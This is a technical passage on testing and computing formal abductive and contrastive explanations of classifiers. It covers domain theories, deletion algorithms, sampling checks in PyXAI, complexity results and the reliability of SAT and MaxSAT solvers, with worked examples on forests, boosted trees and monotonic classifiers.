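| Coverage-based | Feature values or conditions | It covers every possible input the other covers, and at least one more |

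A score can rank any two explanations, while the other two comparisons leave many pairs unranked. Each of the university applicant's three AXps covers someone the others do not, so all three are coverage-based, but only the shortest has the highest score.

A coverage-based explanation may also contain redundant conditions. Once an explanation contains "income above 20", adding "income above 10" does not change which inputs it covers. Such redundancy is one way an explanation can reach 473 conditions. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define a minimal version, which PyXAI computes with a separate function that tries to remove each condition in turn. When every input is possible, the minimal coverage-based explanations are exactly the AXps.

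### Which inputs are possible

A solver may treat "A above 20" and "A above 30" as two unrelated yes-or-no variables. Suppose a model gives class 1 only when both are true, and the instance is A = 33.

| A above 20 | A above 30 | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | A = 15 |
| No | Yes | 0 | Impossible |
| Yes | No | 0 | A = 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | A = 33 |

If all four rows count as inputs, both conditions are needed, because the second row is a counterexample to {A above 30} and the third is a counterexample to {A above 20}. But any number above 30 is also above 20, so the second row cannot occur. A domain theory is a list of such logical links. Once it rules out the second row, {A above 30} is valid, and the set with both conditions is redundant. {A above 20} remains invalid because A = 25 is still a counterexample.

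In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe using a theory as optional. According to PyXAI's *Theories*, users turn it on by declaring which features are numerical, categorical or binary. The same explanation of the same model can therefore be minimal or redundant depending on whether the theory is turned on.

The example follows from a general rule. A set is valid when no allowed input is a counterexample, and ruling out inputs can remove counterexamples but never add any. As long as the instance itself remains allowed:

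- A valid set stays valid, but an invalid set may become valid.
- A redundant set stays redundant, but a minimal set may become redundant.

The second point follows from the first. A redundant set stays redundant because the smaller valid set inside it stays valid, but a minimal set can become redundant if one of the invalid sets inside it becomes valid.

The choice of inputs affects which test results an evaluator can reuse. A set of features that is redundant over all inputs is also redundant under any theory that restricts which inputs are possible. But if a set is invalid when tested over all inputs, the evaluator still has to check that the counterexample is possible under the theory before calling the explanation wrong.

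### Effects on size and number

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) proved that every AXp found without a constraint contains one found with it, so adding a constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer. In the paper's example, a company shortlists a graduate who took probability and artificial intelligence (AI) but not logic. Without the constraint, all three facts are needed to guarantee the decision. The constraint is that students must take probability before AI, and with it "took AI, did not take logic" is enough.

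Adding constraints can increase the number of explanations, because sets that were invalid without them may become minimal explanations. Gorji and Rubin explained why a decision tree predicted a win for X on one tic-tac-toe board. They found eight explanations without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 once the players had to take turns. One of the 46 contains no X, only three blank squares and an O in a fourth, so it relies heavily on the rules of the game.

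A solver must also handle the impossible inputs correctly. Gorji and Rubin showed that ignoring them has the same effect as giving them the instance's class. Giving them the opposite class makes explanations as long as possible. In a study of head injuries, this mistake replaced explanations containing three or four conditions with one that listed every column used to encode a categorical feature.

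Sometimes the theory consists only of patterns found in data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) learned if-then rules that had no exceptions in the training data. In their census example, the only AXp for a prediction of high income without these rules consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. The relationship is "husband", and one rule is that husbands are married, so adding the rules makes marital status unnecessary. That rule is true by definition, but others may fail on new data, which could invalidate explanations that rely on them. The method therefore reports which rules it used so a person can check them.

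Yu and colleagues found that background rules made abductive explanations shorter and faster to compute, but made contrastive explanations longer. An example from PyXAI's documentation shows why contrastive explanations can grow. Alice earns 18, has not repaid an earlier loan and is refused a new one. Without background rules, changing only "income below 30" would reverse the decision, but this leaves her income both at least 30 and below 20. With the rules, she must change either both income conditions or "income below 20" and the condition about the earlier loan.

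### Explanations that come from the theory

A constraint can also create explanations that reveal little about the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud give an example in which the class depends only on feature 1, and feature 1 can be 1 only if feature 2 is also 1. If feature 1 means "pregnant" and feature 2 means "woman", a model that accepts everyone who is not pregnant has two AXps for a man: {not pregnant} and {man}. The explanation {man} is valid and minimal even though the model never uses the person's sex.

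This affects Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias, which counts a classifier as biased if any AXp contains a protected feature. The model here is unbiased, because changing only a person's sex never changes the decision, yet {man} is an AXp. The test's proof fails because it changes the protected features of a counterexample, which here would produce a pregnant man, and the constraint rules that out. The explanation {man} may still interest an auditor, since the model rejects only women, but it does not prove that the model uses sex.

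There can be a great many such explanations. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the class equals the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, any ten of the first 20 form an AXp. That gives 184,756 AXps, plus the one that contains only the last feature.

Coverage removes the surplus in both examples. {Not pregnant} covers all men and some women, so {man} is not coverage-based, and in the larger example only the last feature remains. The disadvantage is the extra computation, because the solver must also establish that no other valid explanation covers more, which is generally a harder kind of problem than searching for a single counterexample.

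Cooper and Amgoud reduce the computation by checking only a sample of the possible inputs. Explanations for different classes can then conflict, as Amgoud and colleagues found with the animal data.

### Only inputs near the instance

A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the class only for inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. Gorji and Rubin define a constraint as any set of inputs, so the same rule applies here, and a smaller distance can make an invalid set of features valid and a minimal set redundant. The distance can be the number of features that differ or, for numerical features, the largest change in any one feature. In the second case the units matter, since a difference of 1 in income means $1 if income is recorded in dollars but $1,000 if it is recorded in thousands of dollars.

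The four-feature classifier, with the instance (0,0,1,1), shows how much the allowed inputs matter.

| Allowed inputs | Number of inputs | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | {1,4}, {3,4} |
| Only those where x₁ = 1 implies x₃ = 1 | 12 | {4} |
| At most two features differ from the instance | 11 | {1,4}, {3,4} |
| At most one feature differs from the instance | 5 | {4} |

The closest counterexample to {4} is (1,0,0,1), which differs from the instance in two features. If we consider only inputs within distance 1 of the instance, this counterexample is excluded, so {4} is valid and feature 1 is redundant in {1,4}. The whole feature space includes the counterexample, so {4} is invalid there.

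The theory in the second row also makes {4} valid, but for a different reason. If the theory is true, (1,0,0,1) never occurs. With the distance limit, that point may well occur, and the explanation would be wrong about it. A user of a distance-restricted explanation therefore needs to know the distance.

### What to write down before testing

The parts of an explanation may be features, encoded columns, conditions or sets of values. A categorical feature with 14 values may become 14 yes-or-no columns, and an explanation that needs several of those columns still uses only one feature. For intervals, the evaluator should also record the step size.

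To specify the allowed inputs, the record should give the range of each feature, any theory and whether it was switched on, and any distance limit. If the theory came from data, the record should include its rules.

A forest's tie-breaking rule can change which explanations are minimal. The forest that refuses Alice a loan has two trees. One always votes to approve, and the other votes to decline her. PyXAI resolves the 1–1 tie as a refusal. If ties counted as approvals, the forest would approve everyone, so the empty set would explain every decision.

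A solver can mishandle ties even when the model is correct. Izza and colleagues (2025) count an input as a counterexample only if another class scores strictly higher than the instance's class. For an applicant whom Alice's forest approves, "decline" would need more votes than "approve", which is impossible because one tree always approves. The solver would therefore find no counterexample to the empty set, even though the forest declines Alice on a tied vote. When the instance's class loses ties, a tie must count as a counterexample.

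A tool's developers may promise subset-minimality for only some of its explanations. PyXAI's developers promise it for sufficient reasons and minimal coverage reasons, but not for ordinary coverage reasons. The evaluator should also check which property a "minimal" explanation is minimal for. PyXAI's tree-specific reasons, for example, are minimal for a condition that is easier to check than validity. Removing any part breaks that condition, but the smaller set may still guarantee the class.

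## Testing one explanation for validity and minimality

Once an evaluator has chosen the parts and the allowed inputs, testing a set of features X takes two steps:

1. Ask the oracle for a counterexample to X. If there is one, X is invalid and the test is over.
2. For each feature i in X, ask the oracle for a counterexample to X without i. If there is none for some i, X is redundant. If there is one for every i, X is an AXp.

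In the four-feature example, {1,2} fails step 1 because the input (0,0,1,0) is a counterexample. The set {1,2,4} passes step 1 but is redundant, because {1,4} has no counterexample. The set {1,4} passes both steps, since (1,0,0,1) is a counterexample to {4} and (0,0,1,0) is a counterexample to {1}.

A set that passes step 2 is an AXp only if it also passes step 1. Removing a feature from an invalid set leaves it invalid, so step 2 finds a counterexample for every feature of the invalid set {1,2}, and an evaluator who ran only that step would mistake {1,2} for an AXp. But if X without some feature is valid, X is valid too, so a single oracle call can prove that X is both valid and redundant.

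### The cost of the test and the evidence it leaves

Step 2 tests only the removal of single features because validity is monotonic. If any proper subset of X is valid, then X without some single feature is also valid.

The test therefore takes at most 1 + |X| oracle calls, where |X| is the number of features in X. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this method the deletion test.

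This shortcut relies only on monotonicity, so it also works for conditions, under a domain theory, or within a distance limit, as long as the allowed inputs stay the same during the test. It fails for probabilistic explanations, which guarantee the class only for most inputs, because their validity condition is not monotonic, as Marques-Silva notes.

A passed test also produces evidence that other people can check. If X is valid, a counterexample to X without i must differ from the instance in feature i, since otherwise it would be a counterexample to X. It matches the instance on the rest of X, so it shows that i is needed but not that any other feature is. Testing an AXp with five features therefore produces five different counterexamples, which anyone with access to the model can confirm in five runs.

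### What the oracle receives

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes the query for a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on the class. The query is a logical formula with two parts. One part encodes the forest and requires the class to differ from the instance's class. The other part fixes each feature in X at its value in the instance. Any input that satisfies the whole formula is a counterexample. If there is no such input, the formula is unsatisfiable and X is valid.

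In their example, a forest of three trees predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, good blood circulation, chest pain and weight. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, and two of the three trees vote "yes". With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, no values of circulation and weight produce a "no", so the formula is unsatisfiable. Releasing either fixed feature makes it satisfiable, so {blocked arteries, chest pain} is an AXp.

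Only the list of fixed features changes between solver calls, so the evaluator needs to encode the model only once. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of yes-or-no variables can be true, is enough for forests that decide by majority vote. Models that add up numerical scores need a solver that can also compare sums.

### A worked example with a boosted tree

A boosted tree is a model of the second kind. Each of its trees adds a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trained on a well-known dataset of iris flowers. It has six trees, two for each of the species setosa, versicolor and virginica. The instance is a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. The totals are 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355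 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa.

Suppose a tool returns {petal length, petal width} as the explanation.

| Features fixed | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length and petal width | 0.72284 | At most 0.64125 | −0.41645 | Valid |
| Petal length only | 0.72284 | At most 0.64125 | −0.41645 | Valid, so petal width is not needed |
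| Petal width only, with petal length changed to 5.0 | −0.41527 | −0.06659 | 0.16249 | Invalid, so petal length is needed |

Both setosa trees test only whether petal length is below 2.45. At a petal length of 1.4, they contribute 0.42762 and 0.29522, which add up to 0.72284 whatever the other features are. Both virginica trees start by testing whether petal length is below 4.75, and at 1.4 they always give a total of −0.41645. Only the versicolor score can vary. Its two trees can give at most 0.36131 and 0.27994, for a total of 0.64125. Setosa therefore wins by at least 0.08159 even when petal width is free, so the explanation is redundant.

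The last row changes only the petal length of the original flower, to 5.0. The setosa score falls to −0.41527, and the prediction changes to virginica, which scores 0.16249. Since the other three features are unchanged, this flower is a counterexample to every set that leaves out petal length. Petal length is also sufficient alone, so {petal length} is the only AXp, as Izza and colleagues state.

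The sum of the highest values from each tree is an upper limit on the score, and it may not be exact because there may be no input that gets all those values at once. Here it is exact, because a flower with sepal width below 2.95 and petal width below 1.7 gets them all. If the sum is below the lowest possible score of the instance's class, the set is valid. If it is above, a solver must search for the highest score that an input can actually reach before validity can be decided. For this search, Izza and colleagues use MaxSAT solvers, which look for the assignment with the greatest total weight among those that satisfy a list of fixed constraints.

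### One input or a proof about all inputs

The two removals in the iris example needed different kinds of evidence. A single flower showed that petal length was needed. To show that petal width was not, the calculation had to cover every flower with a petal length of 1.4. The same difference holds for every AXp:

- One counterexample proves that X is invalid.
- One counterexample to X without i proves that X without i is invalid, so feature i cannot be dropped.
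- Only a proof covering all allowed inputs can show that X is valid.
- Only such a proof, about a smaller set, can show that X is redundant.

Some evaluators replace the oracle with random sampling. They keep the features in X at their values in the instance, choose random values for the others and run the model. Any counterexample they find proves that an explanation is invalid or that a feature is needed. If they find none, they have proved neither validity nor redundancy, unless the samples include every possible input.

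Amgoud and colleagues give a small example in which testing on a sample gives the wrong result for both validity and minimality. A classifier has two yes-or-no features and returns 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. The instance is (0,0), and the sample contains only (0,0) and (0,1). The set {2} looks valid in this sample because no other sampled input has x₂ = 0, but it is invalid over the whole feature space because (1,0) gets class 1. An evaluator who relied on the sample would therefore accept {2} and reject the full set {1,2} as redundant, even though {1,2} is the only AXp.

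Larger samples reduce this risk by an amount that depends on how rare the counterexamples are. If a random input has probability p of being a counterexample, n independent samples contain no counterexamples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that are counterexamples | Chance that 50 samples miss them all | Chance that 1,000 samples miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Below 0.001% |
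| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |

A formal explanation is valid only if it has no counterexamples, so a rare counterexample invalidates it just as a common one would. If 20 yes-or-no features are free and only one of their 1,048,576 combinations is a counterexample, a test of 50 random samples would find it about once in 21,000 runs.

A sampler is still useful as a first pass. It is fast and needs no encoding of the model, and any counterexample it finds is conclusive. The evaluator then needs the oracle only when sampling finds no counterexample.

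### PyXAI's built-in checker

PyXAI's *Class Explainer* describes a function, is_sufficient_reason, that tests an explanation by sampling. The function generates random complete sets of conditions that contain the explanation, 50 by default, and checks whether the model gives them all the right class. Then it deletes one condition, tests whether what remains is still a reason, puts the condition back and moves on to the next. The exact test has the same two steps but uses the oracle instead of samples.

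The function can return True, False or None. An older version of the PyXAI documentation, titled *Sufficient Reasons*, warns that the method is neither deterministic nor complete. The documentation does not define None, but the order of the tests suggests what it means.

| What the samples contain | Likely answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to the explanation | False | The explanation is invalid |
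| No counterexample to the explanation, but one for every removal | True | The explanation is not redundant, but it may still be invalid |
| No counterexample to the explanation, and none for at least one removal | None | The explanation may be minimal, redundant or invalid |

Even a result of True therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is valid. The counterexamples to the removals are real, so they show that no feature is redundant. But an invalid explanation also has a counterexample for every removal, and the test returns True for it whenever the samples in the first step include no counterexample to the full explanation.

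The documentation applies the function to two examples. In one, a hand-made forest with three trees and four yes-or-no features, the function accepts the explanation {x₁, x₄} for the instance (1,1,1,1). The documentation lists all four inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 1, and each gets class 1, which proves validity. The inputs (0,0,0,1) and (1,0,0,0) both get class 0, so neither feature can be dropped.

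The other example uses COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and a forest of 100 trees with 70 conditions. PyXAI computes a sufficient reason with seven conditions, and the checker returns None for it. In the older version of the page, the forest has 68 conditions, the reason has six, and the checker also returns None. This result means only that sampling could not settle the question. It is not evidence that the reasons are wrong, since PyXAI computed them with a solver.

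This result will be common for long explanations, because sampling has to produce a counterexample for every condition. Suppose a correct explanation has 20 conditions, and after each removal 5% of random inputs are counterexamples. With 50 samples per removal, the function finds all 20 counterexamples only about 20% of the time. If the rate were 1% instead of 5%, it would almost never find them all.

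The COMPAS example also shows why the evaluator has to choose a domain theory before testing. When PyXAI converts the seven conditions into readable form, it leaves out any condition that another one implies, and only five remain. The seven-condition reason is therefore redundant under a theory that includes these implications, though all seven conditions may be needed if no theory is used. The choice also affects the samples, because if the function fills in conditions independently, it can return False because of an input that the theory rules out.

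*Class Explainer* also lists a function, is_implicant, that checks whether a set of conditions implies the prediction. With an exact version of this function, an evaluator could run the full test in 1 + |X| calls. But each type of model needs its own version, so the evaluator should first confirm that the version in use tests validity itself and not a stricter condition that is easier to check.

### For contrastive explanations the evidence is reversed

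A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set Y of features that can change the class when only they vary. The same two steps test it, and single removals are enough because this property is also monotonic. If changes within Y can alter the class, so can changes within any set that contains Y. To show that a CXp is valid, it is enough to find one input that has a different class and differs from the original only in Y. Showing that it is minimal requires a proof, for each feature in Y, that no such input exists when that feature is also held fixed. For an AXp, the proof is needed for validity, and an example input for each removal shows minimality.

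| Claim | Evidence for an abductive explanation | Evidence for a contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It is valid | A proof about all inputs | One input |
| It is invalid | One input | A proof about all inputs |
| It is redundant | A proof about all inputs | One input |
| No feature can be dropped | One input for each feature | A proof for each feature |

In the four-feature example, (0,0,1,0) differs from the instance only in feature 4 and gets class 0. This input proves that {3,4} is a valid contrastive explanation but not a minimal one, because changing feature 4 alone is enough. To show that {1,3} is minimal, the evaluator must rule out every change to feature 1 alone and every change to feature 3 alone. That takes two checks here, but a numerical feature may have too many values to try one by one.

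Sampling can therefore confirm that a contrastive explanation is valid and can show that one contains redundant features, but it cannot prove minimality. Sets with one feature are an exception, because the only smaller set is empty, and changing no features cannot change the prediction. For example, the heart patient's prediction changes to "no" when blocked arteries changes to 0, so {blocked arteries} is a CXp.

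PyXAI's is_contrastive_reason function tests a contrastive explanation (CXp) by changing the instance according to the explanation and checking whether the prediction flips. If the explanation is a set of yes-or-no conditions and the function switches all of them, this is the right input to test. When the set is minimal, any change to its conditions that flips the prediction must switch every one, since otherwise a smaller set would be enough. So if the prediction stays the same, the set is not a CXp.

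The function does not test minimality, though. The redundant set {3,4} passes, because switching both features gives (0,0,0,0), which has class 0. The set {2,4} fails, because switching both features gives (0,1,1,0), which still has class 1, even though switching feature 4 alone would have changed the class. An explanation can therefore fail because it is redundant, not only because it is invalid.

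### How hard the test is

The test's running time depends mainly on the time each oracle call takes. Amgoud and colleagues cite a proof that checking validity over the whole feature space is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is the counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking validity against a given sample is easier, taking time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of features, whatever the classifier.

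Whether no feature can be dropped is a question in the class NP, because a "yes" answer has short evidence, one counterexample per feature. Validity is a coNP question. An AXp requires a "yes" to both, and problems that combine an NP question and a coNP question in this way form the class Dᴾ. A standard example is to decide, given two logical formulas, whether the first can be true and the second cannot.

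Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set is an AXp of a random forest is Dᴾ-complete. They reduced from a known Dᴾ-complete problem, deciding whether a set of conditions is a prime implicant of a formula made of n alternatives joined by "or". For each alternative they built a tree that votes 1 exactly when that alternative is true, and they added n − 1 trees that always vote 1. Class 1 gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes, a majority, if any alternative is true, and only n − 1 otherwise. The forest therefore computes the same function as the formula, so a fast test for AXps of forests would also be a fast test for prime implicants of such formulas.

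In principle, two oracle calls are always enough. One checks validity, and the other checks minimality by searching for counterexamples in |X| copies of the model at once, each with a different feature released. But the formula for the second call is |X| times as large, and if it has no solution, the evaluator does not learn which feature is unneeded. Testing each feature in a separate call shows which one is unneeded, and the evaluator can stop at the first feature that is safe to remove.

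For some families of models, both steps take polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A talk by Marques-Silva lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers and certain compiled logical formulas as families for which computing an explanation takes polynomial time. The validity checks for the first three are simple.

In a decision tree, a set of features is valid if every path to a different class contradicts at least one of the set's fixed values. The four-feature tree has two paths to class 0, "x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0" and "x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0". The set {1,4} is valid because it fixes x₁ = 0, which contradicts the first path, and x₄ = 1, which contradicts the second. It is also minimal, because removing either feature makes one of these paths possible.

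For a monotonic classifier, each validity check takes only two runs of the classifier. The evaluator keeps the features in X fixed and sets all the others to their lowest values, then to their highest. Every other input that agrees with the instance on X lies between these two, so if both get the instance's class, every input between them does too. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses algorithms that run in time linear in the classifier's own running time and do not require access to the classifier's internals.

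Four runs of the university classifier are enough to prove that the explanation "work experience, first application, exam" is valid and minimal. Each "yes" raises an applicant's estimated probability, and this applicant answered "yes" to all four questions, so only the lowest-probability input that fits the explanation needs checking. That input has poor grades and a probability of 0.56, which is enough for admission. Removing any of the three features allows a second "no", and with two "no" answers the probability is at most 0.26, which is too low.

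In a naive Bayes classifier, each feature adds a separate amount to the comparison between two classes. The evaluator can therefore set each free feature to the value that most favours the rival class, without trying combinations of values.

In slides from April 2026, Audemard and colleagues list nine kinds of questions about a model that are NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees, decision lists and certain neural networks. They call the result for decision lists somewhat surprising, since a list of if-then rules looks more like a decision tree than a neural network.

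A problem that is hard in theory can still be manageable in practice. Izza and Marques-Silva computed explanations for forests of realistic size, usually in a fraction of a second. In his talk, Marques-Silva also classed boosted trees and decision lists as hard in the worst case but practical, and neural networks as impractical. *Trustable Explainable AI* reports no observable improvement since 2019 in computing ordinary AXps for neural networks, so researchers have turned to explanations that hold only near the instance. If the solver runs out of time while testing the removal of a feature, the evaluator should record that feature as undecided, because an unfinished search does not prove that no counterexample exists.

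### How far to trust the oracle

As Marques-Silva points out, formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers for bugs. The same is true of the oracle that tests an explainer. The evaluator can easily check a counterexample by running the original model on it and comparing the predicted class with the instance's class. If the two classes match, the encoding or the solver has a bug.

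Running the model cannot confirm a solver's report that there is no counterexample. However, many solvers can write out a proof, a list of small logical steps that a separate and much simpler program verifies. The evaluator then has to trust the proof checker but not the solver. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes such certified answers as a hallmark of automated reasoning. These proofs matter most for verdicts of "valid" and "redundant", which depend on the absence of a counterexample.

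Solver errors are a practical concern. In *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, Paxian and Biere (2026) tested MaxSAT solvers, the kind that Izza and colleagues use for boosted trees, by generating millions of random problems and comparing the solvers' answers. In 100 hours of testing, they found previously unknown failures in almost all of 43 solvers from recent competitions. The failures included crashes, severe slowdowns and wrong answers.

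Certificates did not prevent every error. One solver reported a best solution with a certificate that its own verifier accepted, but another solver found a better solution to the same problem. In a test of a boosted tree, such an error could make a rival class's highest score look too low. The evaluator would then call an invalid explanation valid, or a needed feature unneeded. Paxian and Biere detected these failures by running several solvers on the same problem, and an evaluator can do the same before reporting that an explanation is redundant. The organisers of the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation required solvers to pass a collection of the problems that had caused failures, and average failure rates fell by more than half.

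A correct proof shows that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the model. PyXAI's developers acknowledge in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* that they had implemented the tie-breaking rule for random forests incorrectly, which led to some wrong explanations. A proof checker would not detect this mistake, because the proof can be correct for a forest that breaks ties the wrong way. To catch such mistakes, the evaluator can write a separate encoding and compare its predictions with the model's on many inputs, including some that produce tied votes.

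Another approach is to prove that the explainer itself is correct. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They extended the result to a larger family called stable classifiers. They then extracted a working program directly from the proofs, which avoids the bugs a programmer could introduce by translating the algorithm by hand. Their experiments show that the approach scales.

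The guarantee depends on the classifier being monotonic, which someone has to establish separately. If raising a feature can sometimes lower the class, the classifier may assign the same class to the highest and lowest inputs but a different class to one between them. The explanation may then be invalid even if the program has no bugs.

Certification has not yet spread far beyond this family. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends it from computing single explanations to listing them, again for monotonic classifiers. The software project *random forest fxai* aims to do for random forests what Hurault and Marques-Silva did for monotonic classifiers, with an algorithm proved correct in Coq, but its developers describe it as work in progress. For most other models, an evaluator has to test explanations one at a time.

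## How explainers remove unneeded features and why some remain

An explainer can find an explanation with the same kind of oracle call that an evaluator uses to test one. The usual method, called deletion, starts from the set of all features, which is always valid, and tries to remove each feature in turn. It asks the oracle for a counterexample to the current set without that feature, and removes the feature only if there is none. Deletion is older than formal explainability. Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions a view that it is implicit in work from the 19th century.

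In the four-feature example, the class equals x₃ when x₁ = 1, and when x₁ = 0 it is 1 if x₂ or x₄ is 1. For the instance (0,0,1,1), testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {3,4}.

| Feature tested | Set without it | Counterexample | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} | None | Drop 1 |
| 2 | {3,4} | None | Drop 2 |
| 3 | {4} | (1,0,0,1) | Keep 3 |
| 4 | {3} | (0,0,1,0) | Keep 4 |

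The explainer needs to test each feature only once. If removing feature 3 from the current set allows a counterexample, the same counterexample applies to every subset of the remaining features, so later removals cannot make feature 3 unnecessary. If every test is correct, the result is an abductive explanation (AXp), and the run has already produced a counterexample showing that each feature in it is needed.

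An explainer needs no oracle call to drop a feature that the model never tests. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a small boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. The data have 17 features, but the trees test only seven, so an explainer can drop the other ten at once. For a bear, classified as a mammal, deletion then removes every feature except "gives milk". That feature alone gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615, and no other class can score more than 0.2853.

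### How the order of the tests affects the result

Testing the features in the order 3, 2, 1, 4 gives {1,4} instead of {3,4}. The method drops feature 3 while feature 1 is still in the set, and must then keep feature 1. Every AXp can be reached with some order. If deletion first tests all the features outside a given AXp, it drops them all, because the remaining features always include the AXp, and it then has to keep the rest.

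An auditor can check a decision for bias by having deletion test the protected features first. Deletion then drops them all if the other features are enough to guarantee the class. When every input is possible, a protected feature therefore remains only if the decision is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, meaning that changing protected features alone could change the decision.

For images, the order in which features are tested affects how many pixels the explanation contains and how long the search takes. It is best to test the least important features first, but identifying them is the purpose of the explanation. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) call this a circular dependency in *FAME*. Tools avoid it by using a quick estimate of each feature's importance. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) calculate the predicted class's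 guaranteed minimum lead over any other class when only one feature varies. They test the features with the largest leads first.

### Removing several features at once

Deletion needs one oracle call per feature, which is slow when an image has hundreds of pixels. VeriX+, a tool for neural networks, checks whether a whole batch of features can be removed at once. If so, it removes them all after a single call. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and checks each half. This gives the same result as ordinary deletion in the same order, usually with fewer calls. Izza and colleagues note that two related methods, QuickXplain and Progression, may also reduce the number of calls for tree ensembles.

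The oracle has to test the batch as a whole. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 can each be removed from the full set, because {2,3,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,4} are all valid. A tool that ran these three tests in parallel and then removed all three features would return {4}, which is invalid. Parallel tests are safe for finding necessary features, though, because if freeing one feature while all the others stay fixed allows a counterexample, as it does for feature 4, then every AXp contains that feature.

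FAME, the method that Boumazouza and colleagues developed for neural networks, removes batches by calculation. For each rival class, it computes an upper limit on the rival's lead over the predicted class. The limit starts from a baseline, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead, and each freed feature adds the most it could contribute in the rival's favour:

limit for rival i = baselineᵢ + the sum of contributionᵢⱼ over all freed features j.

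If the limit is at most zero for every rival, FAME can remove the whole batch. Adding up the worst cases accounts for any interaction between the features, but it can overestimate the risk, so FAME sometimes keeps features it could have removed.

### What a failed oracle call does to the explanation

If the oracle times out on feature 2 in the first run, the tool has not established whether {3,4} is valid, so it keeps feature 2. It then finds counterexamples for features 3 and 4 and returns {2,3,4}, which is valid but redundant. If the oracle instead times out on feature 3 and the tool treats the timeout as "no counterexample", it drops feature 3 and returns {4}, which is invalid.

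A time-out does not always leave a redundant feature in the explanation. If the oracle runs out of time on feature 1 in the first run, the tool keeps feature 1, which makes feature 3 unnecessary. The tool then drops features 2 and 3 and returns {1,4}, which is an AXp. But an irrelevant feature, such as feature 2, is redundant in every valid set that contains it, so a time-out on one always leaves a redundant explanation unless the tool tests the feature again.

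Deletion also finds contrastive explanations (CXps), the minimal sets of features that can change the class when only they vary. The oracle's answers then have the opposite effect, because the tool drops a feature if the remaining ones can still change the class. It needs a counterexample to drop a feature and must prove that none exists to keep it. Testing the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives the CXp {1,3}. But if the oracle wrongly reports, when the tool tests feature 3, that changing features 1 and 2 is enough, the tool drops feature 3 and returns {1,2}, although no change to those two features alone alters the class.

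The table gives the failure that each kind of error can cause.

| What goes wrong | Known causes | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle reports a counterexample that does not exist | Missing domain theory, loose encoding, rounding, ties counted against the instance's class | Redundant | Invalid |
| The oracle misses a real counterexample | Encoding that leaves out possible inputs, rounding, ties counted in favour of the instance's class | Invalid | Redundant |
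| The oracle gives no answer and the tool keeps the feature | Time limit, incomplete neural-network verifier | Redundant | Redundant |
| The oracle gives no answer and the tool drops the feature | Time limit treated as a result | Invalid | Invalid |
| The tool never tests the feature | Skipped final reduction | Redundant | Redundant |
| The tool tests features separately but drops them together | Parallel removal | Invalid | Invalid |

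The third and fourth rows imply that, for both kinds of explanation, an explainer should keep a feature when the oracle gives no answer. The explanation may then be longer than necessary, but the missing answer cannot make it invalid. The fifth row includes tools that return a decision tree's path unchanged and methods that deliberately omit minimality.

### Time limits and incomplete verifiers

Time limits matter most for neural networks. De Palma and colleagues show a complete run on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The guarantee covers only inputs within a fixed distance of the instance. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can be removed, finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on feature 7, proves that feature 8 can be removed, and times out on feature 9. The tool returns {6,7,9}. This set is valid, but the run shows only that feature 6 is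 needed.

De Palma and colleagues propose putting feature 7 in a separate group of "unknowns" and letting it vary during the later tests. Counterexamples are easier to find when more features can vary, and the verifier now finds one for feature 8 and another for feature 9. The explanation becomes {6,7,8,9}, with feature 7 marked as unknown so the user can see which test the verifier could not finish. But the new set is certainly redundant, because the first run proved that {6,7,9} is valid. A counterexample that changes features 7 and 8 together does not show that feature 8 is needed when feature 7 stays fixed.

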